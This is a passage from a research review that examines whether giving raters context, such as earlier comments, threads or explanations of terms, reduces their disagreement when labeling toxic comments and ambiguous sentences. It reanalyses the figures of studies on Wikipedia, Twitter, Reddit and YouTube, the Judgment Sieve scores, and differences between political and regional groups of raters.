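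The choice of labels can also affect the direction of the change. In Yu and colleagues' table, 34% of the comments that raters labeled hate in context had seemed neutral alone, as had 55% of those labeled counter-hate. They describe the reverse in the text, as if context turned many hateful comments neutral. The table is probably right, since it fits both the overall rate of change and the examples in the paper. If so, context mainly revealed which side a neutral-looking comment was on. Many of the changes to counter-hate would not have appeared in a study with only the labels "toxic" and "not toxic".

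Later papers have misreported the direction of these effects. Xenos and colleagues say the earlier Wikipedia experiments found less toxicity with context, when they found more. Ljubešić and colleagues describe a rise in toxicity for Civil Comments, where Xenos and colleagues had reported mostly falls.

### Whether raters agree more

Pavlopoulos and colleagues measured agreement on 123 Wikipedia comments and found an alpha of 0.72 without context and 0.70 with it. (Both figures are printed with a stray percent sign.) Context did not appear to improve agreement, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. If toxic comments were as rare in the sample as in the whole dataset, the sample would have contained only one or two, and a single changed verdict could have moved alpha by about 0.1.

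Other experiments report agreement only for raters who saw the context. In the Civil Comments study, those raters agreed in 92% of pairs. Few of them felt uncertain after reading the previous post, as only 71 posts had a rater who chose "unsure". There is no matching figure for the earlier raters, and one would be hard to interpret because they had worked on a different project.

Menini and colleagues report that raters who saw the earlier tweets agreed in 85.6% of pairs. Three raters judged each tweet, so they split two to one on about 22% of the tweets, more than twice the share that ended up with an abusive label. The reported kappa is 0.713, but this version of kappa does not account for how rare the abusive label was. Correcting for the actual label frequencies would lower it to about 0.5 at most. Raters therefore still disagreed a good deal after reading the same thread. How much they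 disagreed without context is unknown.

The Reddit study cannot provide a comparison, because Yu and colleagues used agreement to decide which labels to keep. They estimated each rater's competence with a statistical model, discarded the labels of the lowest-scoring rater, and repeated this until alpha reached 0.6. Such models estimate competence largely by comparing each rater's answers with other raters' answers, so someone with unusual values can look incompetent. This procedure may produce better data for training a detector, but it can also remove the disagreement that the contextual claim is about.

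Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing CAD*, gave raters much more context. Two trained raters worked through entire Reddit conversations, labeling about 25,000 posts and comments in light of what came before them in the thread. No one rated them without that context. Nouri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.583 for agreement between the raters, while Yu and colleagues report 0.267 for the same dataset. By either figure, raters who had read the same conversation still disagreed substantially.

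Vidgen and colleagues then had the raters discuss every disagreement with an expert until they reached a consensus. The consensus therefore reflects argument and a detailed rulebook as well as context. The discussions also showed that raters who read the same messages can still have different information. For example, "orange man bad" looks like an attack on Donald Trump, but people use it to mock his critics. Readers who didn't know that would misunderstand the comment even with the full thread. Some of the disagreement that remains after context is added may therefore be due to missing facts.

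Two newer projects add little to the comparison. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of comments from online threads in several languages, reports agreement of 0.2 to 0.6 on toxicity. Some of the disagreement may come from raters who both find an exchange toxic but mark different comments in it. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) labels all of Civil Comments with and without the previous comment, but it uses language models as raters, so its results can't show whether people agree more when they see the context.

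The YouTube study is the best controlled of these experiments. The same ten raters worked in both conditions, but nobody judged the same comment twice. In each round, two raters judged each comment, and every pair of raters shared about the same number of comments. The raters first read whole threads of 10 to 200 comments in order. Two weeks later, they read single comments from many different threads in random order. They labeled each comment acceptable, inappropriate, offensive or violent, and the researchers used a version of alpha that treats these labels as steps on a scale.

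Ljubešić and colleagues calculated each rater's agreement (alpha) with the other nine. The median was 0.582 without context and 0.617 with it, and eight of the ten raters agreed more with the others when they had context (p = 0.014). The gain was clearer for replies to other comments, where the median rose from 0.548 to 0.600 (p = 0.014), than for comments that started a thread, where it rose from 0.607 to 0.617 (p = 0.084). This pattern fits the contextual claim, because a reply depends more on what came before it. But even with context, raters agreed less on replies than on comments that started a thread.

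Context increased agreement on some comments but not on others. Raters were unanimous about a comment on disinfecting a room with a bomb, both before and after they learned which room it was. "Take your country back my fellow citizens!" split the two raters who saw it alone, one calling it violent and the other acceptable, but both raters who read the aggressive thread around it called it violent. Another comment claimed that the deep state was behind everything and "need to be purged". Raters who saw it alone were split between acceptable and offensive, while those who saw it in context were more severe but still split, between offensive and violent.

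The statistical evidence for the overall gain is somewhat weaker than the p-values suggest. The test treats the ten raters' scores as independent, but the agreement between any two raters counts toward both scores. The raters also always saw the comments with context first. Ljubešić and colleagues note that if practice improves agreement, this order would have made the measured gain smaller. But if the raters were bored or tired by the second round, it would have made the gain larger.

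A bigger problem is that context also made unacceptable labels more common, which can raise alpha without reducing the number of disagreements. Treating every label as either acceptable or unacceptable gives a rough estimate of this effect. Without context, 25.9% of labels were "unacceptable" and alpha was 0.582, which means that two raters disagreed on about 16.0% of comments. With context, those figures rose to 28.4% and 0.617, which means that they disagreed on about 15.6%. By this estimate, about two-thirds of the gain in alpha came from the change in label frequencies, and disagreement fell by less than half a percentage point. If replies had the same label frequencies as the whole dataset, disagreement on them fell by about one point, from 17.3% to 16.3%. The exact figures would differ a little because the published alphas are medians and also account for how far apart two labels are.

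The raters' similarity also limits what the study can show. All ten were master's students in their twenties at the University of Ljubljana in Slovenia, studying social sciences or humanities, and each had already labeled about 50,000 comments in earlier projects. Such similar people probably disagree less about values than random internet users do, so more of their disagreement may come from missing facts. They may also have needed more context than American readers to understand comments about American politics. Both could make context look more useful than it would be for a more varied group. Ljubešić and colleagues say they have no reason to expect a very different result from other raters, but they tested no others. Even among these students, agreement with full context stayed below Krippendorff's threshold of 0.667.

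| Study | Comments | Label shift with context | Agreement without context | Agreement with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250, then two sets of 10,000 (Wikipedia) | More toxic | α = 0.72 | α = 0.70 |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 (Civil Comments) | Mostly less toxic | – | 92% of pairs |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 (Twitter) | Less abusive | – | 85.6% of pairs |
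| Yu and colleagues | 6,846 (Reddit) | More hate and counter-hate | – | Raters removed until α reached 0.6 |
| Ljubešić and colleagues | 10,759 (YouTube) | Slightly less acceptable | α = 0.582 | α = 0.617 |

Part of the difference between the Wikipedia and YouTube results may come from how much context raters used. In early trials, Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that crowd-workers who received several earlier comments tended to ignore all of them. They therefore showed only one, and asked whether it was more or less toxic than the comment being judged. Yu and colleagues made raters wait a few seconds before they could see the next comment or submit a label. These measures make raters more likely to have read the previous comment, but one comment may be too little context. On YouTube, the most drastic changes, between acceptable and violent, mostly depended on the topic of the video and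 the discussion as a whole. However, the students read entire threads and still disagreed nearly as often as before.

### Why rare context-sensitive comments limit the average gain

Context can settle a disagreement only if the comment's meaning depends on it, and most comments are clear enough alone. In both the Wikipedia and Civil Comments experiments, only about 5% of toxic/not toxic labels changed when context was added. Suppose raters had been evenly split on all of those comments and context made them unanimous. Two randomly chosen raters would have disagreed half the time on 5% of comments, so the overall share of disagreeing pairs would fall by only 2.5 percentage points. If that share had started at 16%, as estimated for YouTube, it would fall to 13.5%.

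The actual fall in disagreement could be smaller than this. Some labels, like those for the comment about the bomb, change from one unanimous verdict to another, and context sometimes creates a new split. The fall could also be larger, because context sometimes settles a dispute without changing the majority label.

A small average gain in agreement does not by itself refute the contextual claim, because the claim is about conflicts, and people agree about most comments anyway. In the Civil Comments study, raters unanimously found the vast majority of posts non-toxic in both conditions. Context could therefore resolve a large share of the disputes that do occur while barely changing average agreement.

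The Twitter figures allow a rough guess at that share. Context was needed to explain about 590 of the changed labels, and raters who had context were still split on about 1,730 tweets. If those 590 were all disputes, and the only ones context settled, then context resolved about a quarter of all disputes. The true share could be higher, because this guess leaves out disputes that ended without a change in the majority label and counts careless mistakes among the remaining splits. It could also be lower, because some of the 590 were probably never disputes, and raters with context still disagreed about others.

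Context also matters more often for some kinds of comments than for others. Nouri and colleagues report that raters in Vidgen and colleagues' study considered context critical for a third of the abusive entries, which came from Reddit communities that the researchers chose as likely to contain abuse. A random sample of comments, most of them harmless, would understate how often context matters to a moderator who mainly sees reported comments.

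To find more of these comments, Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict how much a post's toxicity score would change with context, and used it to select 250 posts from the two million in Civil Comments. Scores for these posts changed more with context than scores for 250 random posts, and raters more often said that the previous post had helped them. Measuring agreement on posts like these, with new raters in both conditions, would show how well context resolves disagreement where context matters most, but not what share of all disagreements involve such posts.

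## Experiments that separate unclear items from opposed judgments

The studies of online comments recorded one verdict per rater, so they can't show how sure anyone was. A rater who is certain a comment is toxic gives it the same label as one who nearly called it harmless. Added context could make each rater more certain, bring the raters' judgments closer together, or both.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, measured raters' certainty separately from their disagreement, and their results cast some doubt on the idea, which researchers often assume, that more information never increases disagreement. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, expect that supplying missing context, expertise or time to judge will reduce the disagreement that comes from noise and mistakes, while disagreement over beliefs "remains constant". If so, added context could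 lower total disagreement or leave it unchanged, but could not raise it.

### Two scores from one range

Judgment Sieve is a procedure for groups that have to judge many items, such as moderators deciding which posts to remove. Each rater marks the range of scores they would accept for an item instead of choosing a single score. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, for example, a rater might accept anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The rating tool shows example comments along the scale, and the rater compares the new comment with them to set the lower end of the range, then the upper end.

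An item's ambiguity score is the average width of its ranges. If *N* raters judge the item and rater *i* accepts scores from *l*ᵢ to *u*ᵢ, then

ambiguity = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*u*ᵢ − *l*ᵢ)

Disagreement is harder to measure, because wide ranges tend to overlap even if the raters lean in different directions. Chen and Zhang start with the share of one rater's range that a second rater also accepts. From this they subtract the width of the second rater's range, which they take to be the overlap expected if that range had landed on the scale at random. They add up the results for all the other raters, average over everyone, and reverse the sign so that higher scores mean more disagreement:

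disagreement = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ [*o*ᵢⱼ / (*u*ᵢ − *l*ᵢ) − (*u*ⱼ − *l*ⱼ)]

Here *o*ᵢⱼ is the length of the part of the scale that raters *i* and *j* both accept. The score is negative if the ranges overlap more than expected by chance and positive if they overlap less.

Suppose two raters see the comment "Nice work, genius." Neither can tell whether the writer means it, so both mark wide ranges. Then they learn that the writer was replying to a colleague who had deleted a page by mistake. Both now recognize the sarcasm, but one considers it mild teasing and the other considers it humiliating. The last row of the table shows the case where both consider it mild.

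| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Ambiguity | Length of overlap | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without context | 0.2–0.8 | 0.3–0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.23 |
| With context, opposed | 0.2–0.4 | 0.7–0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| With context, agreed | 0.2–0.4 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.80 |

In the first row, each rater shares 0.5/0.6 of their range with the other, or 0.83. Subtracting the other's width of 0.6 leaves 0.23, and reversing the sign gives a disagreement score of −0.23. In the second row, the ranges don't overlap, so the same subtraction gives 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, and the disagreement score is 0.20. Context lowers ambiguity from 0.6 to 0.2 whether the raters end up opposed or agreed, so a researcher who only asked raters how confident they felt would count both outcomes as successes.

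After calculating the scores, the group looks for more context on items with high ambiguity. A new set of raters discusses each item with high disagreement and writes a guideline to prevent similar disputes. The group adds the guideline to the instructions and can then collect new ratings and repeat the process.

### What the scores can miss

A narrow range does not show that a rater has all the relevant facts, because raters who confidently imagine the wrong situation will also mark narrow ranges. In a second task, Chen and Zhang had people rate how similar two words were, with or without sentences that used the words. The pair "bank, money" became more ambiguous with context, because the example sentence was "He sat on the bank of the river" and the raters had probably been thinking of a financial bank.

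If half of the raters had pictured a river and the other half a financial institution, each with full confidence, the pair would have had low ambiguity and high disagreement. Judgment Sieve would have sent it for discussion, although one sentence of context would have settled it. The contextual claim is about disputes like this, so to test it, researchers need to know whether context lowers the disagreement score, not just whether it lowers ambiguity.

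The disagreement score only partly corrects for width, because ranges can't extend past the ends of the scale, so wide ranges can't be far apart. Two ranges of width 0.6 placed at random on the scale have an average disagreement score of about −0.18, compared with about −0.03 for two ranges of width 0.2. Narrowing the ranges can therefore raise the score by itself. In the example above, this effect could account for about a third of the rise from −0.23 to 0.20.

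The disagreement score can also fall when raters remain just as far apart. If the two opposed raters became even more certain and narrowed their ranges to 0.29–0.31 and 0.79–0.81, their score would fall from 0.20 to 0.02. The score also doesn't depend on the distance between ranges that don't overlap. The average distance between the midpoints of the ranges would be a useful check because it doesn't have these problems.

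### Certainty and disagreement after context

For the toxicity task, Chen and Zhang drew 50 short comments at random from the Wikipedia data of Pavlopoulos and colleagues. They recruited 25 Mechanical Turk workers for each of three conditions. The first group saw only the comment, the second also saw the comment it replied to, and the third saw only the comment but had extra guidelines that other workers had written after discussing disputed items. Each worker rated ten comments, so each comment received about five ranges per condition. The word task used the same design, with 50 pairs of words and new workers.

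| Change compared with the bare item | Toxicity | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity of the most ambiguous tenth, with context | −25.7% | −21.4% |
| Disagreement on the most disputed tenth, with guidelines | −11.2% | −22.2% |
| Disagreement on all items, with context | +3.54% | +2.06% |

Context made raters more certain, and the fall in ambiguity across all 50 comments was significant (p < 0.001). But average disagreement rose slightly. Chen and Zhang suggest that clarifying a comment's setting may have brought out raters' different ideas of what toxicity means.

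This explanation is reasonable, but the rise may not be real. Its p-value on the toxicity task was 0.026, above the 0.01 threshold that Chen and Zhang had set in advance. They made eight comparisons, testing two interventions against the baseline on two scores in two tasks. If neither intervention had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would have a p-value this low about 19% of the time. The conditions also had different workers, and each worker influenced the scores of ten comments, so a few people with unusual standards could have shifted the average. The incomplete correction for width might have added to the rise. A percentage change is also hard to interpret for a score that can be zero or negative.

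The safer conclusion is that context made raters more certain, with no sign that it brought them closer together on average. This counts against treating uncertainty and disagreement as the same thing. The conclusion also fits the very small drop in disagreement in the YouTube study.

The clearest case of the two scores moving in opposite directions comes from the word task, where the cause was guidelines rather than context. On the most disputed word pairs, guidelines significantly reduced disagreement but significantly increased ambiguity. One guideline required raters to count antonyms as similar, and another required them to count causes and effects as more similar. Chen and Zhang think such rules made people consider meanings and relationships they had overlooked. These raters became less certain but agreed more, the reverse of what happened in the "Nice work, genius" example.

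### Five comments and regression to the mean

The 25.7% fall in ambiguity is less impressive than it looks, because the most ambiguous tenth contained only five comments, which Chen and Zhang chose for their high scores in the bare condition. As in the Estonian study of subjective texts, such extreme scores would probably have fallen on a second rating even without context, an effect called regression to the mean.

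Suppose all 50 comments were equally ambiguous, with ranges averaging 0.4 in width and a standard deviation of 0.2 between raters. With five ranges per comment, the five highest-scoring comments would average about 0.55 by luck alone. With new raters, their average would fall to about 0.4, a drop of more than a quarter. The real comments surely differed in ambiguity, so luck probably explains less than this, but it could still explain a good part of the observed fall. The result for all 50 comments doesn't have this problem because it involved no selection.

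The guideline condition is a partial control. Its workers rated the same five comments, also without seeing the previous comment, so regression to the mean should have lowered ambiguity there too. Chen and Zhang found a significant fall only with context (p < 0.001), which suggests that context had some effect. But the guideline workers also had five new guidelines to apply. If these widened their ranges, as guidelines did for the disputed word pairs, the widening would have hidden some of the regression. The most useful comparison is directly between context and guidelines, and that difference was not significant.

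The five comments with the most *disagreement* are more relevant to the contextual claim. Guidelines reduced disagreement on these by 11.2%, while context had no significant effect, even though regression to the mean should have lowered disagreement in both conditions. This counts only slightly against the claim, because five comments are too few to detect anything but a large change and the context was just one earlier comment.

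Guidelines reduced disagreement only half as much for toxicity as for word similarity, and Chen and Zhang suspect that disputes about toxicity are harder to resolve. One reason is that some of the guidelines still require judgment. "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic" settles some cases by definition, but a rule against condescending statements leaves raters to disagree about what is condescending. When Chen and Zhang applied the guidelines to all the items, neither ambiguity nor disagreement fell.

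They also simulated the complete procedure by replacing the ratings of the most ambiguous items with ratings made with context, and the ratings of the most disputed remaining items with ratings made under the guidelines. Both scores fell slightly in both tasks, but not significantly, and some of the fall was again probably due to regression to the mean.

Chen and Zhang still have a good reason to add context before starting a discussion. Earlier research found that discussion often fails when the item is unclear, because people argue about different things. Context may therefore be necessary, but not sufficient, to resolve some disputes.

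### Which disputes discussion can settle

Whether discussion resolves a disagreement may depend on its cause. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) studied this with 316 Mechanical Turk workers. One task was to decide whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, and the other was to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place, using an official definition of each relation.

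Workers first labeled the texts alone and said why others might disagree with them. The researchers then put the workers in groups of three, each with one dissenter, to discuss the text in an online chat over two rounds. Finally, each worker chose a label again without seeing the others' new choices. Workers could also answer "irresolvable", which gave them an alternative to giving in. A dispute counted as resolved only if everyone in the group agreed on one of the two original labels. After some workers dropped out, 308 groups remained, about a third of which had only two people.

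For the sentences about people and places, 49% of workers expected missing context to cause disagreement, but only 4% did for the reviews they checked for sarcasm. For sarcasm they more often blamed contradictory evidence within the text, and after the discussion 43% blamed different definitions of sarcasm. The 4% figure is surprising, since sarcasm might seem to depend heavily on knowing the writer or the product. Perhaps these workers thought they had enough information to recognize sarcasm, or didn't notice what they lacked.

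Disputes that workers attributed to personal taste were the hardest to resolve. In Schaekermann and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of reaching agreement were about one-ninth as high for a group whose members all blamed taste as for a group in which nobody did. In the same comparison, the odds were about one-quarter as high for unclear definitions and for contradictory evidence. Missing context, as a reason for disagreement, did not improve the model's predictions enough to be included.

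This pattern fits the idea that some disagreements are about facts, which people can settle, and others are about standards, which they often can't. However, the model used the causes that workers named after the discussion. A group that has argued for two rounds without agreeing may conclude that the matter is one of taste, in which case the failure to agree led to the diagnosis. Using the causes that workers named beforehand would have avoided this problem.

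Blaming missing context did predict whether groups that agreed had reached the *correct* answer. The researchers could check this only for 25 expert-labeled sentences about people and places. The odds of a correct answer were about 18 times higher when all members blamed missing context than when none did, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 300.

Discussion also did not give workers the missing facts. The official rules told them not to guess at information missing from the sentence, so a group could settle a dispute over it by pointing to the rule. One worker said that referring to the definition of "lived in" had made the answer clear. These groups agreed because they had a shared way to handle missing context, not because they received more of it.

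The discussion itself seems to have helped, since workers did not become more accurate when they only judged the texts again, or when they saw that others disagreed but could not talk to them. But agreement was more likely when one member wrote much more than the others, so some groups may have agreed because the others gave in to a persistent member. Workers initially disagreed more about sarcasm, the more subjective task, than about people and places, but the odds of resolving a dispute did not differ significantly between the two tasks.

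### Disagreement where values are hardly at stake

Raters who still disagree after seeing the context may not hold opposed values. The best evidence comes from a task with almost no moral content. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) asked raters to assume that one sentence was true and judge how likely this made a second sentence, using a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". For example, if a woman is on a beach with her feet in the water, she is certainly outside, but her hair may or may not be brown.

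The main study covered 496 pairs of sentences, with an average of 39 ratings each. To find out whether raters formed separate camps, the researchers fitted two models to most of the ratings for each pair, one with a single cluster of answers and one that allowed several. They then tested which model better predicted the remaining ratings. About 20% of the pairs had a sizable second cluster, so disagreement on those pairs was not just random scatter. For one pair, people disagreed about whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully.

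Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recognized that raters might fill in missing details differently, which is the contextual claim applied to language. To test this, they took sentences from Wikipedia and made a second version of each by replacing one word with a related word, such as its opposite or a more general term, using 300 word pairs in all. Some raters judged the two words alone, some judged the two full sentences, and some saw the whole paragraph around the original sentence.

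| What raters saw | Variance of ratings | Advantage of the model with several clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Two words | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Two sentences | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| A paragraph and a sentence | 0.56 | 0.22 |

Both measures rose with context, contrary to what the researchers had expected. In one example, most people who saw only the words agreed that "boating" may or may not involve "picnicking". When raters read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, a larger group thought the text ruled out picnicking and a smaller group thought it left the question open. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people share conventional "default" interpretations of words on their own, but differ in how they work out what the writer of a fuller text was trying to say.

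In the table, the step from sentences to paragraphs comes closer to testing added context than the step from words to sentences. The clusters became clearer between words and sentences, but the question also changed, from whether boating implies picnicking to whether a sentence about boating implies a sentence about picnicking. Between sentences and paragraphs, the second sentence stayed the same and raters only learned more about the first. The variance rose substantially at that step, but the advantage of the model with several clusters did not change significantly.

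The extra variance could therefore be due to tiredness or skimming, as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski acknowledge, since inattention scatters ratings without dividing raters into camps. The scoring may also have contributed, because they rescaled each rater's answers to have the same spread within every batch. If a batch contained only one level of context, and longer texts moved more of its pairs toward "may or may not be true", the variance within pairs would rise even if raters' original answers were no further apart. The cluster comparison mostly avoids this problem because rescaling affects both models equally.

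Despite these doubts, the raters still split into camps when they were given a full paragraph. Hardly anyone's moral values depend on whether boaters picnic, so the remaining disagreement must come from differences in how people read and reason. Raters of toxic comments also have to interpret language, so these differences probably explain some of the disagreement that remains after they see the context.

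Context reduces disagreement much more when it supplies the specific fact that divides people. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023), raters did a similar inference task with ambiguous sentences. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.12 on the original sentences, but rose to 0.67 when the sentences were rewritten to spell out a particular meaning. With the usual three labels, a change in label frequencies could explain the whole rise only if about 86% of the labels for the ambiguous sentences had been the same.

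On average, 93.7% of the raters also accepted every genuine meaning of a sentence as plausible, so many who had given opposite answers would have recognized each other's interpretation. This is strong evidence that the contextual claim is right about some disagreements. But the researchers had chosen the sentences for their ambiguity and knew which detail to add. The Wikipedia paragraphs in Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's experiment were whatever text surrounded a sentence, which is closer to what a moderator gets from the rest of a thread.

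Added context can also produce agreement by telling raters what to value. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had people choose the better of two AI answers to vague questions such as "Is coffee good for you?" Some raters also saw follow-up questions with the user's replies, such as whether the user had high blood pressure. For each of three pairs of AI models, three people judged each of 100 examples, and agreement was the average share of judgments that matched the majority. When only the raters saw the context, agreement rose by 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points, but none of these gains was significant. When the AI models had also used the context to write their answers, agreement rose by 3.0 to 8.7 points, and only the largest gain was significant. Raters with context first had to check whether each answer met each of the user's stated needs, so they had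 a shared list of criteria as well as more facts. Two people who would want different travel plans for themselves can agree on which plan suits a family on a tight budget, because the user has already decided what matters.

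## Raters from different social groups who see the same context

An overall agreement score mixes differences in values with slips, fatigue and personal habits. Comparing groups of raters helps to separate the values from the rest. Suppose 70% of left-leaning raters call a comment toxic, but only 40% of right-leaning raters do. Slips are unlikely to explain this 30-point gap, because they happen in both groups and largely cancel out when researchers average over many people. Values that a group shares remain in its average, because they push members' ratings in the same direction.

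### What a gap between groups can show

The contextual claim implies a clearer prediction about the gap between groups than about total disagreement. Even if context settled every real dispute, raters would still disagree with each other about as often as they contradict themselves. But if two groups had differed only because they pictured different situations, the gap between them should disappear once they see the same context. The ten students who rated the YouTube comments were too similar to one another to allow a comparison between groups.

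A large gap may barely show up in total disagreement. If shares *p*ᴬ and *p*ᴮ of two equally large groups call a comment toxic, then

disagreement between groups = average disagreement within groups + (*p*ᴬ − *p*ᴮ)²

In the example, two raters disagree 54% of the time if they come from different groups and 45% of the time, on average, if they come from the same group. The 30-point gap between the groups raises disagreement by only nine points, so a study that reports a single agreement score could easily miss the gap.

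Carelessness that is equally common in both groups can shrink a gap between them but can't create one. If a fifth of each group answered by tossing a coin, the 30-point gap would fall to 24 points. Long context that tires raters could therefore narrow the gap without resolving any disagreement.

The gap also misses some conflicts. If a dispute divides both groups in the same way, there is no gap between them. Gaps in opposite directions cancel out when researchers average over many comments. For example, left-leaning raters might object more to jokes about immigrants, while right-leaning raters object more to jokes about Christians.

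Most importantly for the contextual claim, groups can differ in what they know as well as in what they value. Members of a group targeted by a coded insult may recognize it at once, while outsiders may mistake it for an ordinary word. Explaining the insult should move the outsiders toward the insiders' verdict and hardly change the insiders' own. If both groups understand the insult and still disagree, the disagreement can't be due to missing vocabulary.

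### A political gap that widened

*A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* (Madhyastha, Founta and Specia, 2023) compared groups of raters with and without context. The comments were 1,500 that Reddit moderators had removed, and the context was the title and image of the post each comment replied to.

The researchers divided the comments into three batches of 500. They compared women with men on one batch, left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning people on another, and people under 30 with people over 30 on the third. Three Mechanical Turk workers from each group judged each comment without its context, and three others from the same group judged it with the context. The table shows the share of comments that a majority of each group's three raters called toxic.

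| Groups | Without context | With context | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left / right | 27.4% / 10.2% | 34.8% / 4.8% | 17.2, then 30.0 |
| Left / center | 27.4% / 23.4% | 34.8% / 31.0% | 4.0, then 3.8 |
| Women / men | 50.6% / 47.4% | 55.7% / 51.4% | 3.2, then 4.3 |
| 30 and over / under 30 | 29.6% / 22.2% | 34.2% / 31.0% | 7.4, then 3.2 |

The gap between left and right widened sharply because the same titles and images made left-leaning raters see more toxicity and right-leaning raters see less. The gap between women and men hardly changed. The age gap narrowed, but it was not significant in either condition.

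The gap between left-leaning and right-leaning raters also widened with context in their individual votes, so it wasn't only an effect of counting majorities, which can exaggerate a gap in opinion. Madhyastha and colleagues also report how many comments received at least one "toxic" vote, which puts bounds on the vote totals. Left-leaning raters voted "toxic" at most 18 percentage points more often than right-leaning raters without context, and at least 20 points more often with it.

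Overall agreement also fell when raters saw context, from 65% to 57% in the gender batch, from 60% to 55% in the politics batch, and from 59% to 51% in the age batch. Kappa fell in all three. These changes are much larger than those in the Wikipedia and YouTube studies, and they go against the contextual claim.

However, raters with context also answered a different question. They judged the whole sample, including the title and image, and could call it toxic even if they found the comment harmless. Across all three batches, 37.9% of ratings with context were "toxic", compared with 33.5% without. But raters marked the comment itself as toxic in only 81.2% of the toxic cases. If that share applies to individual ratings, raters found the comment toxic in only about 31% of the ratings with context. The broader question could therefore explain the entire increase in "toxic" ratings.

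The broader question probably doesn't explain all of the political gap. In each of the three experiments, raters marked the comment as toxic in roughly 75% to 85% of toxic cases. Applying this range to left-leaning raters would reduce their 34.8% to between 26% and 30%. That is still at least 21 points above the right-leaning raters' 4.8%, while the gap without context was 17 points. The gap also grew when counting only confident votes, from 16.0 to 21.6 points.

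A more serious doubt is that each group's ratings in each condition may have come from as few as 30 people, since each worker could rate up to 50 samples. The change in the gap depends on four such sets of people, so if the rates at which individuals said "toxic" had a standard deviation of 20 points, the change would have a standard error of about 7 points. The researchers' significance tests compared verdicts on the same comments and did not account for this variation between people.

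A few right-leaning workers could also have contributed by clicking "not toxic" on everything, which was quicker because the form asked raters to highlight the offending parts only if they chose "toxic". Right-leaning raters disagreed with each other on at least 36% of comments without context and at most 33% with it. They might have agreed more because the context persuaded them that the comments were harmless, or because more of them were rushing.

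The selection of raters probably made the groups look more alike. To qualify, workers had to match the researchers' labels on at least seven of eight sample comments, all from the time of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests. People whose standards were very different from the researchers' would have been more likely to fail. The political labels were also rough, since workers placed themselves on a left-right scale whose meaning varies between countries.

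The experiment gives no sign that context reduced disagreement between raters on the left and right, and some evidence that it increased disagreement. One possible reason is that the post showed raters which side a comment was attacking, and they were more willing to excuse attacks on their opponents. Researchers can't test this with the published totals. They would need to compare the gap between left and right raters on comments that attack the left with the gap on comments that attack the right.

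Values may not explain every change in the gaps. Without context, women and men considered about the same share of comments sarcastic (22.0% and 23.6%). With context, women's share rose to 37.4% but men's to only 26.0%. Sarcasm depends mainly on what the writer meant, so the two groups seem to have drawn different conclusions from the same post. The sarcasm gap between age groups halved, from 8.8 to 4.4 points, because older raters recognized much more sarcasm once they saw the post. This would fit a difference in background knowledge if younger people find internet humor easier to recognize without context.

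### Explaining the words

Context is more likely to narrow a gap between groups when it supplies a fact that only one of them knows. According to *Supporting Online Toxicity Detection with Knowledge Graphs*, unfamiliar slang and specialist terms can make raters disagree about whether a text is toxic and whom it targets. In a sample of 19,000 texts, about 3% contained group-related terms that raters had missed. The share could be higher among texts that raters disagreed about.

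A 2024 experiment tested this remedy by adding explanations of what hate-speech terms mean. The researchers measured agreement between members of the targeted group and non-members before and after adding the explanations. Agreement rose by up to 11.3% on average because non-members' labels moved toward those of the targeted group. This is what we would expect if non-members had lacked knowledge of the terms.

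This is good evidence that some disagreement between groups comes from differences in context, though "up to" means that the gain was smaller in some comparisons. But if an explanation describes a word as a slur, raters have nearly been told which label to choose. In a stricter test, the explanation would cover whom the term refers to and how people use it, without calling it offensive.

Information about the speaker can also affect ratings. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap and colleagues (2019) told some raters that a tweet was probably written in African American English. These raters were less likely to find such tweets offensive than raters who saw only the text. Some may have learned that a word that sounded hostile to them was ordinary in that dialect. This result shows a shift in labels, but it does not show whether Black and white raters agreed more with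 each other.

### Regional differences over the same comments

Other studies gave all their raters the same amount of context. They measure how much people disagree when they have that much information, but can't show how context affects disagreement.

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive English comments were on a five-point scale, with each comment shown on its own. Each person rated 40 comments, then answered a questionnaire about moral values. At least three people from each of eight world regions rated every comment. Half of the comments were ones that had tended to divide earlier raters, so the dataset overstates how often people disagree about ordinary comments.

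Ratings differed between regions, and cultures also differ in how they judge actions. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis of these ratings, found significant differences between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. Average ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the Sinosphere (China and its neighbors) to 1.19 in Arab countries, on a scale from 0 to 4. Age, gender and socioeconomic status did not account for the differences.

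But ratings varied far more between people within a region than between regions. Region accounted for only 0.7% of the variance in ratings and country for 2.9%, while differences between individuals accounted for 39.5%. Where someone lives therefore does little to predict how they will rate a comment. The 39.5% includes differences in how people use the scale and imagine the writer, as well as any moral disagreement. Someone who always imagines a hostile writer, for example, would give high ratings throughout.

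Of the six moral concerns the questionnaire measured, care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination) explained part of the regional difference. People rated comments 0.14 points more offensive if they scored one point above their country's average on care, and 0.05 points more offensive if they did so on purity.

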